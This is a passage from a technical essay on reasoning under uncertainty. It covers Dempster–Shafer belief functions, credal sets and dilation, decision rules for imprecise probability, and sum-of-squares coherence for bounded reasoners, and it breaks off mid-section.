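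The sets "flu" and "flu or cold" overlap in the patient's case, so we can add three mutually exclusive states of the evidence, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and specify which diseases each state leaves open. Belief in a disease is the total probability of the states that entail it. The probabilities form an ordinary distribution on one small Boolean algebra, and events outside that algebra get a range of probabilities rather than a single value.

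This reading suggests an alternative to Dempster's rule for updating on evidence. In the three prisoners puzzle, one of three prisoners will be executed, each with probability 1/3. Prisoner 1 asks the jailer to name another prisoner who will be spared, and the jailer names prisoner 2. If prisoner 3 is condemned, the jailer had to give this answer. If prisoner 1 is condemned, he could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he chooses. Depending on how he chooses, the probability that prisoner 1 is condemned lies anywhere between 0 and 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, because it counts the whole 1/3 for prisoner 1 as compatible with the answer.

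The same thing happens if he names prisoner 3. Someone who bets at these numbers will sell a ticket on prisoner 1's execution for 1/3 before the jailer speaks and buy it back for 1/2 whatever he says, so she is certain to lose 1/6.

Fagin and Halpern (1990), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, define a different rule for conditioning on an event B:

Bel(A | B) = Bel(A and B) / [Bel(A and B) + Pl(not-A and B)].

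This gives the full range from 0 to 1/2 in the prisoners' case, so she would no longer buy the ticket back for 1/2. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, objects that the rule does not let a reasoner process evidence one piece at a time. To learn two facts, she must condition her original belief function on both together. Fagin and Halpern trace many of the theory's problems to confusing generalised probabilities, which we can update, with summaries of evidence, which we can combine.

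### Belief as the probability of a proof

Pearl interprets Bel(A) as the probability that the evidence proves A. The evidence supplies several possible sets of premises, which he calls theories, each with a probability. Bel(A) is the total probability of the theories that imply A. Dempster's rule joins one theory from each source and conditions on the joint theory being consistent.

On this reading, belief need not be a good guide to action. Pearl notes that an engineer diagnosing a circuit wants to know how likely it is that a component is faulty, not how likely it is that the evidence proves the fault. In a second example, Peter tosses a fair coin to guess whether Mary's sandwich is ham or turkey, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Neither result of the toss alone proves that Paul will win, so his belief in winning is 0. That belief rises to 1/2 if he learns that the sandwich is ham,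 and also if he learns that it is turkey. Paul might therefore pay to find out what is in the sandwich, although he already knows that either answer would have the same effect on his belief.

The same reading explains a problem with rules. Suppose "if A then B" has certainty 0.9 and "if not-A then B" has certainty 0.7. Intuitively, belief in B should be at least 0.7. But the usual encoding treats each rule as a statement that may or may not hold, and proving B in both cases requires both rules, so belief in B is only 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Dividing the cases more finely lowers it further, because the proof then needs more rules.

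Belief functions can't represent some common states of partial knowledge. Suppose we know that E₁ and E₂ each have probability 1/2 but know nothing about how they are related. Each of the four combinations of E₁ and E₂ might have probability 0, so none of them can have any mass. E₁, not-E₁, E₂ and not-E₂ then each need a mass of 1/2 to have a belief of 1/2, but these masses add up to 2 and a belief function's masses must add up to 1. A reasoner who has considered two questions only separately therefore can't use a belief function to record exactly what she knows. The credal sets in the next section can represent such a case.

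Philippe Smets's transferable belief model separates belief from betting. A reasoner who has to bet divides the mass of each set equally among its members and uses the resulting "pignistic" probability. In Paul's case this gives the right answer, 1/2. It doesn't help with the three prisoners, where Dempster's rule has already left no mass on sets with more than one member.

Pearl proposes using belief functions only to summarise evidence for a reasoner who already has an ordinary prior. To combine the two by Dempster's rule, we multiply the prior probability of each answer by its plausibility and rescale. For the witness who is reliable with probability 0.8, A has plausibility 1 and not-A has 0.2, so a prior probability of 1/2 for A becomes 5/6. Nothing else in the belief function affects the result, so Pearl doubts that the full formalism is worth having.

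### Missing evidence and missed deductions

Standard belief functions still require logical omniscience. Every set with positive mass lies inside the set of all answers, so the certain event has belief 1. If A entails B, then every set inside A is also inside B, so Bel(A) cannot exceed Bel(B). A reasoner with no evidence puts all her mass on the set of all answers, but her belief in Peirce's law is still 1. If the possible answers respect arithmetic, her belief that 2^67−1 is composite is also 1. A range can represent missing evidence, but not the missing calculation that would have shown Mersenne that this number is composite.

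Pearl's word "proof" doesn't change this, because he means logical consequence, whether or not anyone can find a derivation. We could change the definition so that a theory proves A only if it has a proof of A in at most k steps. Mersenne's belief that 2^67−1 is composite would then be 0, with a plausibility of 1, until k was large enough for the calculation, when both would become 1. If no theory contains a contradiction, belief can only rise and plausibility can only fall as k grows, so the range between them never widens. But a range from 0 to 1 does not reflect how rare primes are near 2^67, so we would have to add that information separately.

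The new numbers also need not form a belief function. Every belief function satisfies

Bel(A or B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A and B).

Suppose a single theory has probability 1 and proves each of A and B in k steps, but needs k + 1 steps to prove "A and B". The right-hand side is then 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, but a belief cannot exceed 1.

Hidden contradictions can also expose a reasoner to a sure loss. In Ana's journey, suppose a reasoner is certain of the three conditionals that lead from a high river to Ana being late. A witness who is reliable with probability 0.8 reports that the river is high, and an independent witness who is reliable with probability 0.7 reports that Ana is not late. Finding the conflict takes three steps of modus ponens, so a reasoner limited to two steps keeps beliefs of 0.8 and 0.7 in the two reports. A bookmaker can sell her a ticket on each report for 1.50 in total. At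 most one ticket will pay 1, so she loses at least 0.50.

She finds the contradiction at the third step. The witnesses now disagree just as the earlier pair did, so Dempster's rule reduces her beliefs to 0.55 and 0.32. This gives a limited rule for how thinking changes belief. A deduction can reveal a conflict and remove the mass that depended on it.

Gaifman's fixed set of available sentences works better than a limit on proof steps. In the liberal version, local proofs from each theory rule out some valuations, and we can assign the theory's mass to the set of valuations that remain. This gives a belief function on the local algebra that represents both missing evidence and limited proofs, though tautologies still have belief 1.

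Programs have used the provability reading. An assumption-based truth maintenance system records which sets of assumptions prove each conclusion. Pearl's *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* reports that Laskey and Lehner added numerical uncertainty to such systems and that Gregory Provan used them to compute belief functions. If the assumptions cannot conflict, a program that stops early may report too little belief in a conclusion, but never too much.

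### Lattices and four-valued logic

*Belief functions on lattices* (Grabisch, 2008) extends belief functions from Boolean algebras to any finite lattice, including those that, like Birkhoff and von Neumann's, violate the distributive law. The belief in x is the total mass of the events that imply x, and Dempster's rule assigns each product of a mass on x and a mass on y to the lattice's "x and y". Plausibility also needs a suitable negation, which exists exactly when reversing the lattice's order leaves its structure unchanged. Grabisch suggests belief functions as a natural candidate where distributivity fails, because ordinary additivity is then too restrictive.

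However, belief functions on a lattice can't reproduce all quantum probabilities. One example uses two perpendicular lines in a plane and the two diagonals between them. If the system's vector lies along the first line, quantum theory gives that line probability 1, its perpendicular 0 and each diagonal 1/2, for a total of 2. In this lattice, only the impossible event lies strictly below a line, so the belief in a line equals its mass, and the masses of the four lines total at most 1.

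Dempster's rule also treats any two different lines as contradictory, because they meet only at the origin. If one source supports the first line and another supports a diagonal, the rule discards the mass for the case where both are right, although the two questions are merely incompatible. In a partial Boolean algebra, the conjunction of the two lines is undefined, so the rule doesn't determine where that mass should go.

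Belnap–Dunn logic allows evidence to support both a sentence and its negation, so conflict need not be discarded. Bílková and colleagues consider a milder version of Zadeh's example. One doctor assigns 0.9 to disease a and 0.1 to disease b, while the other assigns 0.9 to disease c and 0.1 to disease b. The classical rule makes b certain. In Belnap–Dunn logic, the product 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 goes to "a and c", and the resulting beliefs are 0.9 in a, 0.9 in c and 0.19 in b.

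If each doctor also states that the patient has only one disease, these three beliefs stay the same, but the contradiction "a and not-a" now has a belief of 0.9. Bílková and colleagues treat such a result as a reason to investigate again, and incomplete evidence as a reason to investigate further. Like the clerk's credences, belief in this logic need not be 1 for "A or not-A", but if A entails B, belief in B must be at least as high as belief in A. Belief can also exceed plausibility, so the two numbers no longer always form a range.

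### What combination costs

A mass function can need far more numbers than an ordinary distribution, because it may assign a number to every nonempty set of answers. Combining the reports is hard even when each witness reports just one set. Pekka Orponen proved in 1990 that applying Dempster's rule is #P-complete, or as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. With n witnesses, there are 2^n combinations of who is reliable, and the rescaling depends on the total probability of the combinations in which reliable witnesses contradict each other.

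Shafer and Roger Logan found an efficient algorithm for evidence with a simpler, hierarchical structure, where any two reported sets are either nested or disjoint. *Using hierarchies to efficiently combine evidence with Dempster's rule of combination* (Pinto Prieto and de Haan, 2022) shows that a program can check in polynomial time whether evidence has this structure.

Sampling is another option, and Pearl mentions Monte Carlo methods by Nic Wilson. A program can draw at random which witnesses are reliable, discard draws with contradictory reports, and count how often the reports in the remaining draws imply A. In Zadeh's example, it would discard 9,999 of every 10,000 draws on average. It must also decide on each draw whether the reports imply A, which may be a hard logical problem.

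### Random-set neural networks

A random-set neural network, introduced by Manchingal and colleagues, assigns beliefs to sets of classes, whereas an ordinary image classifier assigns a probability to each class. Ten classes form 1,023 nonempty sets, but a hundred form more than 10^30, so the designers choose a limited number of sets, guided by which classes a trained network represents similarly.

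In *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), the training target for an image labelled "cat" is a belief of 1 in every chosen set that contains "cat" and 0 in every other set. Möbius inversion converts the network's beliefs into masses by subtracting the contributions of smaller sets. The masses define a range of probability distributions, and a wide range indicates that the network lacks the knowledge to choose between classes. For a single prediction, the network can use Smets's pignistic probability.

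On image benchmarks, Manchingal and colleagues report that their design is more accurate than Bayesian networks and ensembles, and better at detecting images unlike the training data. *Random-Set Large Language Models* (2025) applies the design to predicting the next token, the word or part of a word that a language model generates. It groups similar tokens into a manageable number of sets. In tests with Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-2 on two question-answering datasets, the modified models answered correctly more often than the standard versions. These were small models from 2023, so the tests are weak evidence about current systems. Newer papers extend the approach to data about connected objects (*Random-Set Graph Neural Networks*, 2026) and to generative models (*Epistemic Generative Adversarial Networks*).

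No training target puts mass on a set of several classes, such as "cat or dog". An image labelled "cat" has a target mass of 1 on "cat" alone. Any mass the network puts on larger sets therefore comes from its failure to fit the targets, and only experiments can show whether that mass tracks missing knowledge. *Epistemic Deep Learning* also leaves out the empty set, so the network cannot indicate that an image belongs to none of the known classes.

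These networks also don't account for what their classes mean. *A neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026) criticises them for treating labels as unrelated and including no logical constraints, and proposes adding rules that connect broad classes with narrow ones. The problem is greater for a language model, because its events are sets of possible next tokens. When asked whether 2^67−1 is prime, the model may spread its mass over "prime" and "composite", but its belief function doesn't connect that answer with its answers about the number's factors.

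## Imprecise probability and the events on which it is precise

Suppose a reasoner knows that two events each have probability 1/2 but knows nothing about how they are related. A belief function cannot represent this state of knowledge, but a credal set can. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that includes its boundary and every weighted average of its members. This reasoner's credal set contains every distribution that gives both events probability 1/2. In imprecise probability, the theory of credal sets, many events have a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Some events still have an exact probability, and these need not form a Boolean algebra.

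### From gambles to credal sets

De Finetti asked for a single price at which a person would either buy or sell a bet. Peter Williams later began with a simpler question, which is whether she would accept a given gamble. A gamble is an uncertain reward, possibly negative, whose size depends on what turns out to be true. It is desirable to her if she would accept it. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, give four conditions that her set of desirable gambles should meet:

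- It contains every gamble that might gain and cannot lose.
- It does not contain the gamble that always pays 0.
- If it contains a gamble, it contains every positive multiple of that gamble.
- If it contains two gambles, it contains their sum.

These conditions rule out sure loss, and they also rule out accepting any gamble that might lose and cannot gain. If she accepted such a gamble, she would also accept the opposite gamble by the first condition, and their sum by the fourth. But the sum always pays 0, and the second condition forbids accepting a gamble that always pays 0.

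The gambles she accepts determine her prices. The lower expectation of a gamble is the most she would pay for it, and the upper expectation is the least she would sell it for. For a ticket that pays 1 if an event occurs, these are the event's lower and upper probabilities. For example, she might buy a ticket on rain at any price below 0.30, sell one at any price above 0.50, and do neither at prices in between.

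The credal set then consists of every distribution that gives each gamble at least its lower expectation. In the rain example, it contains the distributions in which the probability of rain, p, is between 0.3 and 0.5. We can recover a gamble's lower expectation from the set by taking the smallest expectation that any distribution in it gives the gamble. A gamble that wins 3 if it rains and loses 1 otherwise has expectation 4p − 1, which is at least 0.20, so she accepts it. If the prize is only 2, the expectation is 3p − 1, which may be as low as −0.10, so she does not accept it.

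A credal set contains slightly less information than the set of gambles a person accepts. Zaffalon and Miranda describe two people who both think a coin is fair. One rejects all even-money bets on it, while the other accepts those that win on tails. Both have the same credal set, which contains a single distribution. The missing information matters when someone learns that an event to which she gave probability 0 has occurred. Conditioning her distribution on that event would mean dividing by 0, but she may still have a definite attitude to gambles that are called off unless the event occurs.

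### Natural extension

Judgments about some events limit the probabilities of others. Suppose P(A) = 0.6 and P(B) = 0.7. Someone who holds a ticket on each event and owes 1 gains 1 if both are true, gains nothing if only one is, and loses 1 if neither is. A ticket on "A and B" never does worse than this, so it is worth at least 0.6 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.3. It also never pays more than a ticket on A, so it is worth at most 0.6. Two distributions reach these bounds:

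| | A and B | A only | B only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Highest | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Averages of the two give every value in between. If A and B were independent, P(A and B) would be 0.42, but the two judgments don't imply independence. Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* gives the general rule that P(A and B) is at least the larger of 0 and P(A) + P(B) − 1, and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B).

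The range from 0.3 to 0.6 comes from natural extension. It starts with the gambles a person has accepted, adds every gamble that might gain and cannot lose, and then adds all sums of positive multiples of these gambles. Zaffalon and Miranda compare it to logical deduction, where the gambles that cannot lose correspond to tautologies.

In this field, "coherent" usually has a stronger meaning than the one used so far. A coherent reasoner avoids losses and also accepts whatever her other judgments imply. If she has the two probabilities above but will pay only 0.10 for a ticket on "A and B", no bookmaker can profit from her caution, but she is incoherent in the stronger sense because her other prices commit her to paying up to 0.30.

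With finitely many outcomes and finitely many linear judgments, a credal set is a solid with flat faces. Škulj (2022), in *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities*, notes that linear programming can therefore find the bounds efficiently. Judgments of independence are harder to include because they are not linear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of two distributions under which X and Y are independent, one giving each event probability 1/3 and the other 2/3. Under their equal average, each event has probability 1/2, but "X and Y" has probability 5/18 instead of the 1/4 that independence requires. A credal set containing both distributions must also contain this average, so it cannot express the judgment that X and Y are independent.

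### The events that stay precise

Suppose exactly one of four outcomes occurs, and the events {1,2} and {1,3} each have probability 1/2. If outcome 1 has probability t, then outcome 4 also has probability t, and outcomes 2 and 3 each have probability 1/2 − t. t can be anything from 0 to 1/2, and the credal set contains one distribution for each value of t.

Consider all probability distributions on {1,2,3,4} that give {1,2} and {1,3} probability 1/2 each. An event is precise if all these distributions give it the same probability. Both {1,2} and {1,3} are precise, but their intersection, {1}, may have any probability from 0 to 1/2. Only six of the 16 events are precise: the impossible event, the certain event, {1,2}, {3,4}, {1,3} and {2,4}.

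Derr and Williamson (2023) prove in *Systems of Precision* that precise events always form a pre-Dynkin system, which is a collection of sets of outcomes that contains the empty set, the complement of each member, and the union of any two members that do not overlap. For a credal set the proof is short. If every distribution gives A the probability a, then every distribution gives not-A the probability 1 − a. If they also all give probability b to an event B that does not overlap A, they all give "A or B" the probability a + b. When A and B overlap, the probability of "A or B" also depends on P(A and B), about which the distributions may disagree.

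Derr and Williamson call two precise events compatible if their intersection is also precise, and show that every pre-Dynkin system is a union of Boolean algebras. In the example, two Boolean algebras serve as contexts, one generated by {1,2} and the other by {1,3}. So a nonclassical event structure can arise even though every distribution in the credal set satisfies the ordinary axioms on all 16 events.

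Pre-Dynkin systems do not always satisfy Kochen and Specker's rule that pairwise compatible events belong to a common Boolean algebra. If a reasoner knows only that, for any two of three yes-or-no questions, the four pairs of answers are equally likely, the probability of three "yes" answers can still be anywhere from 0 to 1/4. So no Boolean algebra of precise events contains all three "yes" events, although any two of them are compatible. A pre-Dynkin system can therefore describe someone who can compare any two of the questions but never all three, which a partial Boolean algebra cannot do.

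*Dynkin Systems and the One-Point Geometry* (Beardsley 2025) reports that Patrick Suppes proposed using pre-Dynkin systems to represent the events of quantum mechanics. But they cannot represent all quantum events, because the 18-vector algebra has no truth assignment, while each outcome in a pre-Dynkin system gives one in which the sets containing that outcome are true.

No joint distribution produces the four-question state, so its credal set is empty, whereas many fit the four-outcome example and the reasoner just doesn't know which is right. Derr and Williamson prove that a probability on a pre-Dynkin system extends to an ordinary probability on all sets of outcomes exactly when it is coherent. They identify contextuality with incoherence, which is right when every bet is settled.

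The same question arises with ordinary data. Derr and Williamson mention learning algorithms that cannot query all of a person's attributes together, for example because of privacy rules. Suppose an algorithm has one table for A and B, another for B and C, and a third for C and D. If the tables agree about B and C, a joint distribution always exists, because we can draw A and B from the first table, then C given B from the second, then D given C from the third. If we add a fourth table for D and A, there may be no joint distribution, even if it agrees with the others about D and A.

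Fagin and Halpern's inner measure also applies to pre-Dynkin systems, but its bounds can be needlessly wide. In Derr and Williamson's version of the example, {1,2} has probability 0.5 and {1,3} has probability 0.2. The only precise event inside {2} is the empty set, so the inner measure of {2} is 0. But outcome 1 has probability at most 0.2, so outcome 2 must have probability at least 0.3. Natural extension gives this bound because it combines both judgments.

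### Dilation

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and, independently, a second coin of unknown bias. Let p be the second coin's probability of heads, which may be anything from 0 to 1. The probability that the coins match is p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which equals 1/2 whatever p is.

Now she sees the fair coin land heads. The coins match only if the second coin also lands heads, so the probability of a match is p, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the fair coin lands tails, the probability is 1 − p, which has the same range. Either result therefore replaces an exact probability with the full range from 0 to 1. Pedersen and Wheeler define dilation as a case where every possible result of an observation widens an event's probability range at both ends.

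The two coins give the same credal set as the four-outcome example. Let {1,2} be "the fair coin lands heads" and {1,3} be "the coins match". Then {1} is "both coins land heads", and its probability ranges from 0 to 1/2. Dividing by 1/2 gives the probability that the coins match given that the fair coin lands heads, which ranges from 0 to 1. In general, if A and B are precise and B has positive probability, then P(A | B) is precise exactly when A and B are compatible.

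Fagin and Halpern's rule produced dilation in the three prisoners puzzle too, where an exact 1/3 became a range from 0 to 1/2.

### Is dilation a defect?

The philosopher Roger White used the following example in 2010 to argue against imprecise credences. You know nothing about whether some sentence X is true. White takes a fair coin and writes whichever is true, X or not-X, on the heads side and the other on the tails side. He then paints over the coin's markings and tosses it, and it lands with X uppermost. Your credence that it landed heads was 1/2, and it now ranges from 0 to 1. But if you know nothing about X, seeing it on top seems irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads.

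Pedersen and Wheeler reply that dilation requires possible dependence between the events. If you were nearly certain of X, seeing X on top would be strong evidence for heads, and if you were nearly certain of not-X, it would be strong evidence for tails. Seeing X is irrelevant only if X has probability exactly 1/2, which you have no reason to believe. Likewise, in the case of the two coins, seeing the fair coin land heads makes a match more likely if p is above 1/2 and less likely if p is below 1/2.

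White also appeals to the Reflection Principle, which requires your present credence to equal the credence you expect to have later. You know that your range for heads will soon be 0 to 1 whatever you see, so perhaps it should be 0 to 1 already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that each distribution in the credal set obeys the principle. With the two coins, a distribution that assigns probability 0.8 to a match after heads assigns it 0.2 after tails, and these average to 1/2. Heads and tails lead to the same range, but they change each distribution in opposite directions.

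The effect on decisions is harder to dismiss. Suppose a ticket costs 0.40 and pays 1 if the coins match. Before a person sees either coin, the ticket's expected gain is 0.10 under every distribution, so she accepts it. If she sees the fair coin first, the expected gain may be as low as −0.40, and she declines if she accepts only desirable gambles. She can predict this, so she should be willing to pay up to 0.10 to avoid seeing the coin. By Good's theorem, someone with a single distribution never has a reason to pay to avoid information.

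One response to dilation is to change the updating rule. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) studies rules that can narrow a range rather than widen it. But *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) warns that if the range narrows whatever one observes, it is as if knowledge came "out of thin air". Dempster's rule avoided dilation in the prisoners puzzle but led to a sure loss. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, also consider ruling out credal sets that can dilate. With the two coins, this would exclude any range for p that extends on both sides of 1/2, which seems strange.

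Giving up numerical probabilities would not necessarily help either, since Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, find similar losses of opinion in a much broader class of theories. On balance, dilation seems to describe the evidence correctly, because the original 1/2 came from the symmetry of the fair coin, not from any knowledge of the second coin. If so, a narrow range of probabilities does not indicate strong evidence, and an agent that assumes it does will make mistakes.

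### Choosing with a credal set

When the distributions in a credal set disagree about which option is best, the agent needs a further rule. Suppose she can choose one of four options that depend on the coin of unknown bias:

| Option | Expectation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Win 10 on heads | 10p | 0 to 10 |
| The same bet, for a fee of 1 | 10p − 1 | −1 to 9 |
| Win 10 on tails | 10 − 10p | 0 to 10 |
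| Take 4 for certain | 4 | 4 |

The main rules give four different answers:

- *Interval dominance* rejects an option if even its highest expectation is below another option's lowest. It rejects nothing here.
- *Maximality*, which Peter Walley favoured, rejects an option if some other option has a higher expectation under every distribution. It rejects only the bet with the fee.
- *E-admissibility*, due to Isaac Levi, keeps an option only if it is best under at least one distribution. It also rejects the certain 4, because for every p one of the free bets is worth at least 5.
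- *Γ-maximin* chooses the option with the highest lower expectation, which is the certain 4.

So Γ-maximin chooses an option that E-admissibility rules out. The first three rules can leave several options open, while Γ-maximin always settles the choice except for ties. Γ-maximin also explains a common pattern of choices that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. The lower probabilities are 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow", so both preferences are correct under Γ-maximin.

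Sequences of choices cause more trouble. In an example from Adam Elga, an agent is offered two bets in turn on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Together they win 5 for certain. But each bet alone has an expectation between −10 and 15, so an agent that uses Γ-maximin and considers them separately refuses both.

Elga argued in 2010 that no rule for credal sets could forbid refusing both bets, but acknowledged in an erratum that some rules do. An agent that uses Γ-maximin and knows that both offers are coming accepts both, because it can see that accepting the second after the first guarantees a total gain of 5. As with the clerk's memos, the choice depends on whether the agent considers the offers together.

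### What natural extension asks of a bounded reasoner

Like belief functions, credal sets require logical omniscience. Buying a ticket on Peirce's law for 0.99 can only make money, so the first condition on desirable gambles requires Pettigrew's student to accept the bet. Zaffalon and Miranda say explicitly that a coherent person is fully aware of what her judgments imply.

Working out those implications can be very hard. Linear programming runs in time polynomial in the number of outcomes, but that number doubles with every independent yes-or-no question. George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether given probabilities for sentences of propositional logic are consistent, meaning that some distribution fits them all. The problem is at least as hard as satisfiability, because a formula can consistently have probability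 1 exactly when some valuation makes it true. A solution is still easy to check, because if any distribution fits k judgments, then so does one that gives positive weight to at most k + 1 valuations.

A reasoner who stops after using only some of her judgments, or drawing only some of their consequences, has not excluded every distribution she could. Her probability ranges are therefore too wide, but they still contain the correct ranges. Suppose P(A) = 0.6, P(B) = 0.7 and P(C) = 0.8. At first she might notice only that the probability of all three together is at most 0.6. Once she finds that "A and B" has probability at least 0.3, she can combine this with P(C) to raise the lower bound for all three from 0 to 0.1.

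Wide ranges also protect her from bookmakers. The bettor who had not read Euclid lost money because she sold a ticket on "2^66 × (2^67−1) is perfect" too cheaply. If her range for that sentence had been 0 to 1, she would not have sold the ticket for less than 1, and the trade would not have happened. Given her credence of 0.9 that 2^67−1 is prime, Euclid's theorem narrows the range to between 0.9 and 1. In general, any bet she accepts with wide ranges is one she would also accept with the correct ones. So if her judgments are consistent, stopping early never exposes her to a sure loss, although it may make her decline bets that would certainly make her money.

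This protection fails if her judgments are inconsistent. Any three of the clerk's four memos can be true together, so checking them three at a time reveals no inconsistency. But no distribution fits all four, so there is no correct range for her bounds to contain, and a bookmaker who checks all four can still exploit her.

A range of probabilities can also be so wide that evidence doesn't change it. If a reasoner begins with a range from 0 to 1 for "n is prime", the range stays the same even after n passes Rabin's test ten times, because the distributions that started at 0 or 1 stay there and others still fill the space between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia. If her lower probability starts at 0.001 instead, the same results raise it to about 0.999.

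Mersenne could have left his range for "2^67−1 is prime" at 0 to 1 until he did the calculation. To account for how rare primes are, he would have had to add a judgment of about 0.02, which contradicts the axioms of arithmetic. If he had then stopped calculating early, he would only have hidden the contradiction, whereas in a local algebra he could have held the judgment consistently.

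## Coherence that can be checked in polynomial time

The theory of credal sets requires a reasoner to accept every gamble (an uncertain reward) on which she might gain and cannot lose. She can check the outcomes one by one if there are only a few, but if the reward depends on many unknown quantities, it may be very hard to tell whether the gamble is safe. *Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality* (Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues, 2017) therefore only requires her to accept gambles that she can efficiently certify as safe.

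### Certifying that a gamble is safe

Their gambles are polynomials in unknown numbers. Suppose a gamble pays

4x⁴ + 4x³y − 3x²y² + 5y⁴.

Despite its minus sign, the polynomial 4x⁴ + 4x³y − 3x²y² + 5y⁴ is never negative, because it equals (2x² + xy − 2y²)² + (2xy + y²)². A polynomial that can be written this way is called a sum of squares, and the squares are a certificate that anyone can check by multiplying them out.

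A computer can search for such certificates. It lists the products of the unknowns up to half the polynomial's degree, then looks for a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues that gives the polynomial when multiplied by this list on both sides. If such a matrix exists, the polynomial is a sum of squares. Semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming to matrices, finds a suitable matrix to any required accuracy in polynomial time.

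Deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative, on the other hand, is NP-hard. Suppose we want to split the whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ into two groups with equal sums, which is an NP-complete problem. The polynomial

(a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ)² + (x₁² − 1)² + … + (xₙ² − 1)²

is 0 only if every x is 1 or −1 and the two groups balance. If we subtract a small enough fee, the resulting gamble can lose exactly when a split exists. A reasoner who could recognise every safe gamble could therefore solve the splitting problem.

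The new theory still requires her to accept sums and positive multiples of gambles she accepts, but it weakens two other conditions. She need only accept sums of squares up to a chosen degree, and she need only reject gambles that a sum of squares shows to be sure losses. To test her judgments, a program searches for a combination of accepted gambles that a sum of squares shows will always lose at least 1.

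In some cases this weaker standard is equivalent to the full one. David Hilbert proved in 1888 that every polynomial that is never negative is a sum of squares if it has one unknown, has degree 2, or has two unknowns and degree 4. For example, if the reasoner knows the means and standard deviations of two quantities, squares of degree 2 give the exact limits on their covariance. Benavoli and colleagues used the prices of 22 options on the S&P 500 share index to bound the probability that the index would end above a given level. Their bounds matched those of the full theory, but this was an easy case with only one unknown.

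### The Motzkin polynomial

In all other cases, some safe polynomials are not sums of squares. The best-known example is due to Theodore Motzkin, and Benavoli and colleagues use a variant of it:

f = 1 + x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − x²y² = 1 + x²y²(x² + y² − 1).

If x² + y² is at least 1, then f is at least 1. Otherwise x²y² is at most 1/4, so f is at least 3/4. Its exact minimum is 26/27.

Suppose f were a sum of squares of polynomials. None of them could contain x³, because its square would add a positive x⁶ term that nothing could cancel. Once x³ is excluded, the absence of x⁴ from f excludes x², and the absence of x² from f then excludes x. The same steps exclude y³, y² and y. The polynomials can therefore contain only 1, xy, x²y and xy². When such a polynomial is squared, only the square of its xy term contributes to x²y², so the coefficient of x²y² cannot be negative. That coefficient is −1 in f,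 so f is not a sum of squares.

The argument does not involve the constant term, so f + 1,000,000 is not a sum of squares either. A reasoner limited to degree 6 may therefore refuse f even with 1,000,000 added to its payoff, although f alone would always pay her at least 26/27. Benavoli and colleagues avoid such extreme refusals by restricting the unknowns to a bounded region. Under a further technical condition, the reasoner's lower expectations then approach the correct ones as the degree rises.

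### Expectations without a distribution

In the full theory, a credal set of probability distributions represents the reasoner's beliefs. In the weaker theory, a set of linear functionals does. A linear functional L assigns a number to every polynomial up to the chosen degree, so that the value of a sum is the sum of the values and multiplying a polynomial by a constant multiplies its value. It must also satisfy two conditions:

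- L(1) = 1.
- L(h²) ≥ 0 for every polynomial h of at most half the chosen degree.

The expectations of a probability distribution always meet these conditions, if they exist, but some functionals that meet them don't come from any distribution. Benavoli and colleagues give an example, L, with L(x²y²) = 66 and L(x⁴y²) = L(x²y⁴) = 17. Then L(f) = 1 + 17 + 17 − 66 = −31, whereas every distribution gives f an expectation of at least 26/27. We can still write L as a weighted average over points, but only with some negative weights.

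Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019), in *Computational Complexity and the Nature of Quantum Mechanics (Extended version)*, point out that x and y look ordinary when considered separately. Every safe polynomial in one unknown is a sum of squares, so one ordinary distribution matches the values L gives to powers of x, and another matches those for powers of y. The problem appears only in the values for products of x and y.

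Computer scientists call these functionals pseudo-expectations. To solve a hard optimisation problem, a sum-of-squares algorithm looks for the pseudo-expectation that gives the objective its highest value. This value is an upper bound on the true maximum, and the algorithm may be able to turn the pseudo-expectation into an actual solution. Boaz Barak and David Steurer, who helped develop the method, interpret pseudo-expectations as the beliefs of an observer with limited computing power.

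### The four questions at degree 2 and degree 4

The four questions in a ring show how the degree affects a reasoner's beliefs. Under a joint distribution, the probabilities of A=B, B=C, C=D and D≠A add up to at most 3, while quantum theory allows 2 + √2, or about 3.41. If "yes" is 1 and "no" is −1, the total is 2 + S/2, where S is the expected value of AB + BC + CD − DA. Benavoli and colleagues show that classical probability limits S to 2, while a pair of entangled particles gives 2√2. The comparison of degrees below is not theirs, but it leads to the same two numbers.

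A degree-2 reasoner can square only polynomials of degree 1. She also knows that A², B², C² and D² all equal 1. With these facts she can check that

2√2 − S = [(B − (A + C)/√2)² + (D − (C − A)/√2)²] / √2.

S is therefore at most 2√2, and the total is at most 2 + √2. To show that she can reach this limit, we represent each question by an arrow of length 1 in a plane, with B pointing east, D north, C north-east and A south-east. We give each single question the value 0 and each product the cosine of the angle between its two arrows. A square then never has a negative value, because its value is the square of a constant plus the squared length of a combination of arrows. AB, BC and CD each have the value 1/√2, and DA has −1/√2. Each of the four statements therefore has a probability of about 0.854, and the total is 2 + √2, or about 3.41.

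At degree 4, the reasoner can use a simpler certificate:

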